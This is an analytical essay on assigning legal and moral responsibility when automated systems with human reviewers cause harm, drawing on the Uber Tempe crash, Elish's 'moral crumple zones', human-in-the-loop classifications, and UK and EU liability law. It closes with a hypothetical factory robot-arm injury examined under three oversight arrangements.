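Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can take the blame for a machine's failure despite having had limited control over it, which protects the technology's reputation. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Blame can shift to the operator in this way whether or not anyone intends it.

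One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators shut off emergency cooling pumps and part of the reactor core melted. Early headlines blamed human error. But a valve had stuck open, and the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was left. The operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full.

Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. All 228 people on board died. News reports led with the pilots' mistakes and mentioned only later that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

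Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish notes that the facts emerged slowly and that the technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned. This suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed when an accident gets immediate publicity and they seem to have had a chance to prevent it. Both were true in Tempe. News sites repeatedly showed video of Vasquez looking down, and within days the police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault.

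Elish's account fits how people responded to the crash, but it fits Vasquez's position less well. The operators at Three Mile Island were misled by the instruments they were watching, whereas Vasquez had a clear view of the road and working brakes but wasn't looking. In court, the prosecutor said she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Uber had trained her for three weeks and banned phone use at the wheel. People who share a road with a test car haven't agreed to take part in the test, and they depend on the driver to pay attention.

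The kind of failure matters. Experiments show that people who monitor a reliable machine tend to stop noticing its errors. A driver can't simply promise to avoid this, though she can promise not to watch television. However, boredom makes watching television more tempting. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and the NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation.

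The behaviour of other drivers would help show whether the fault lay mainly with the job or with Vasquez. Uber employed 254 of them in Tempe. If the cabin videos had shown that a third regularly used their phones, most of the fault would lie with the job, which few people could do properly. If they had shown only Vasquez doing it, the case against her would be stronger. Uber could have checked this before the crash, and its failure to do so is a good reason to hold the company responsible too.

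One party's blame for a failure doesn't reduce another's. Vasquez can be fully responsible for looking away while Uber is fully responsible for relying on one unsupervised person to make up for known weaknesses in its software, much as Boeing relied on the 737 MAX's pilots. The more troubling part of the outcome is that no court examined Uber's decisions.

Those decisions also mattered more for preventing the next crash. Uber made changes that Vasquez could not have made. It put a second person back in its cars, left Volvo's automatic braking on, and installed cameras that alert drivers who look away for several seconds. It also told the NTSB that its new software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, according to Fortune.

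### How much the person can change

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies arrangements by how much a person can affect the machine's result. It models the person as an oracle, a term from the theory of computation for an outside source that a program can stop and consult before it continues with the answer. A question to the person counts as real only if the answer can change the result, and stopping the machine doesn't count as changing it.

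| Class | What the person can do | Example with the steam valve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial monitoring | Let the machine finish, or stop it | Accept or refuse 45 percent |
| Endpoint action | Answer one real question, which settles the result | Choose between 43, 45 and 47 percent |
| Involved interaction | Answer many real questions while the machine works | Say which thermometer to distrust, then which product matters most, then choose a setting |

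Accepting or refusing a single proposal is therefore in the weakest class, and so is a veto. Baum and Laux separate the two, but Chiodo and colleagues focus on how much of the person's knowledge can affect the result. An operator who can only accept or refuse 45 percent cannot tell the program that 43 percent would be better.

"Trivial" is a misleading word for monitoring machines that move, because an operator who can only refuse a robot arm's dangerous swing can still prevent an injury. Chiodo and colleagues accept that stopping a machine is a crucial safety role. They also class the Uber car as trivial monitoring, which is debatable because a driver who takes the wheel can change where the car goes.

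They prefer involved interaction but claim it has an unavoidable drawback. People learn something about what the machine is doing from each question, so they can explain the result better. However, the result then depends on many human answers and computational steps, and it becomes hard to say which of them caused the harm. With a single approval, it is clear who said yes, but there is little evidence of why the machine made the proposal.

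Their argument for this trade-off is conceptual, and good records could probably make the trade-off less severe. If a plant stored every question, every answer and the exact version of the software, engineers could rerun the decision with one answer changed and see whether the harm still occurred. This would work only if the program always gave the same output for the same inputs.

Responsibility can also be clearly assigned to the wrong person. An approval log identifies who pressed "accept", but someone else may have been better able to prevent the accident. The arrangements that make blame easiest to assign are therefore also the most likely to produce what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

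Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts look to British asbestos law when nobody can tell which decision caused the harm. Some workers developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos, and no one could tell which employer's fibres had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused.

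Parliament reversed that rule for mesothelioma within months, and victims can now claim the full amount from any one responsible employer. If liability for a robot injury were proportional and the software supplier had gone bankrupt, the victim would lose the supplier's share of the compensation.

Chiodo and colleagues also cite the Tempe crash as a case where a company escaped responsibility and its employee became a scapegoat. They say Vasquez bore both civil and criminal liability, which is hard to reconcile with Uber's settlement. They would still hold people liable for serious negligence, and streaming a show while responsible for a moving car might well count.

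### Laws that move responsibility to a company

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns some of the responsibility before any crash happens. A car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene. Each approved model has an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which must make sure the model continues to meet that test.

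While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for how it drives, for example if it runs a red light. That person still has to make sure the car is insured and take over when it issues a takeover request with enough notice. Someone who ignores the request becomes responsible for the driving again when the notice period ends.

The company doesn't inherit the driver's criminal liability for driving offences. Regulators can fine it, order it to fix the problem, or withdraw the car's authorisation. The company commits a crime if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds safety information they need, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Under a 2018 law, the car's insurer compensates victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government says it plans to bring the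 full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

Uber's test car would not have qualified as self-driving under this Act, because it needed someone to watch it. A British safety driver in Vasquez's position would still legally be the driver. But a company that wants to sell a car as self-driving has to accept that the occupant may stop watching, and can't blame the occupant if that happens.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI and updates. An injured person must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to make oversight possible but doesn't settle who pays compensation when oversight fails.

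Three of the directive's rules matter especially for machines with human reviewers.

- The manufacturer owes the injured person the full amount even if someone else's mistake, such as an operator's, helped to cause the injury. It can then try to recover part of the money from that person or their employer under national law.
- If the injured person has a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer can show otherwise.
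- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or its causal role, provided that the injured person shows it is likely.

### One injury under three arrangements

Suppose a factory in the EU buys a new robot arm in 2027 to move metal castings from a conveyor to a pallet. A worker steps behind the pallet to clear a jam. The arm's camera fails to detect the worker, and the arm swings round and breaks the worker's wrist. A separate scanner should have stopped the arm, but the company that installed the arm left the area behind the pallet uncovered.

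The machine makes the same mistake under each arrangement, and only the operator's role differs.

| | The operator approved the move | The operator failed to veto it | No operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could the operator be liable? | Yes, if they could have seen the danger | Yes, if they had a duty to watch and enough time | There isn't one |
| What could the employer have done wrong? | Required too many approvals, or trained the operator badly | Given the operator other work or too short a veto window | Removed review without enough testing |
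| Could the manufacturer be liable? | Yes, if the arm was defective | Yes, if the arm was defective | Yes, if the arm was defective |
| Could the installer be liable? | Yes, for the gap in the scanner's coverage | Yes, for the same gap | Yes, for the same gap |
| Most useful records | What the screen showed, and for how long | Whether the warning appeared and where the operator was | Tests, software versions and sensor data |

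When an operator has approved the action under investigation, the log records who approved it and when, but investigators also need to know what the operator could see. If the screen showed only the arm camera's picture and the worker wasn't in it, the operator had no way to spot the danger. If a second camera showed the worker's legs and the operator pressed "accept" after half a second, the case against the operator is much stronger. Workload matters too, since an employer that requires 2,000 approvals in an eight-hour shift leaves about 14 seconds for each, even without breaks.

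When an operator misses a veto, the log may contain nothing from them. Baum and Laux note that someone who watches and deliberately lets an action go ahead makes no causal difference to it. The entry would be blank whether the operator judged the move safe, was reading a phone, or was dealing with another alarm. Proving negligence therefore requires showing that the warning appeared, that the stop button worked, and that the operator was free to watch.

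Uber's cabin camera provided evidence of where Vasquez was looking, and Uber's failure to review the video also counted against the company. Employees may reasonably object to being filmed all day, but without such a record they may find it harder to prove that they were paying attention.

When no operator approves the arm's actions, investigators have to look at decisions that people made months earlier. They would ask who judged that the arm could run without approval, what tests supported that judgement, and who decided where to point the scanner. Companies hold most of the records of these decisions, so the directive's disclosure rule would matter a great deal to the worker. If the factory had substantially modified the arm's software without the manufacturer's involvement, the law could treat the factory as the manufacturer.

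Claims against the employer depend on the country. In Germany, for example, statutory accident insurance pays the injured worker, who generally can't sue the employer or a colleague for the injury unless they caused it deliberately. The insurer can recover its costs from an employer or colleague who was grossly negligent. Prosecutors in many countries can also charge individuals with negligently causing an injury.

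A careless operator doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes for a defective arm, but the manufacturer could use the operator's role to argue that the arm wasn't defective. It could say that the instructions required an attentive reviewer and that the arm was reasonably safe with one. A court would have to consider how people could be expected to use the arm in practice. The worker's lawyers could cite experiments on automation bias to argue that the manufacturer should have expected tired reviewers to miss things.

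### Reviewers who are there to take the blame

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, accuse companies and commentators of using the phrase "human in the loop" to make systems sound safer than they are. The phrase reassures people, as greenwashing does, without showing what the human achieves. They also point to legal incentives. Some protections in EU data law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company may avoid them by adding a person. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded some systems in which a human played a role, which encouraged companies to say a human was involved.

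These incentives mostly concern decisions about people, such as whether to give someone a loan. They are weaker when a robot injures someone in the EU, because an operator's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer of a defective product owes. A company could still benefit if prosecutors and the public blame the operator.

Neither Wilson and colleagues nor the Tempe case shows a company hiring reviewers in order to blame them. Uber went from two people per car to one after a new tablet made it easier to take notes, which suggests it thought the second person was no longer needed. Vasquez would have been equally exposed to blame whatever Uber's motive, so it is more useful to ask whether a reviewer has the time, information and authority to refuse than to ask why the company hired one.

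A weak reviewer may also make decisions worse. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies in which people working with AI performed worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. This is a concern where a reviewer can replace the machine's right answer with a wrong one. It applies less to an operator who can only refuse a robot's movement, at least where refusing is safe.

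The best argument for keeping an identifiable decision-maker is that without one, nobody may answer for the harm. Elish discusses what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls "the problem of many hands". So many programmers, managers and executives contributed to the Therac-25 that it was hard to tell what each was responsible for. A named person can explain a decision to an injured worker or a regulator, and expecting to do so gives that person a reason to check carefully.

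An approval step can both assign responsibility and improve safety. Elish describes a 2015 Tesla proposal under which drivers would approve each automatic lane change by using the turn signal. This would have made it easier to hold drivers responsible, but it would also have prompted them to check for a motorcycle that the car had missed. If drivers had too little time or information to do anything but agree, the step would have become a way to shift blame onto them.

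The identifiable person can also be someone other than the operator at the screen. Someone at Uber decided that one safety driver was enough, and had far longer to think about it than Vasquez had to react. The British Act reflects this by requiring companies to nominate an individual to answer for the safety information they provide, who can be prosecuted if it is false. A factory could do something similar by recording, next to each operator's approvals, which manager set the number of approvals per shift and the length of the veto window. Investigators could then identify the operator who missed a danger and the manager who decided how much time the operator had to notice it.
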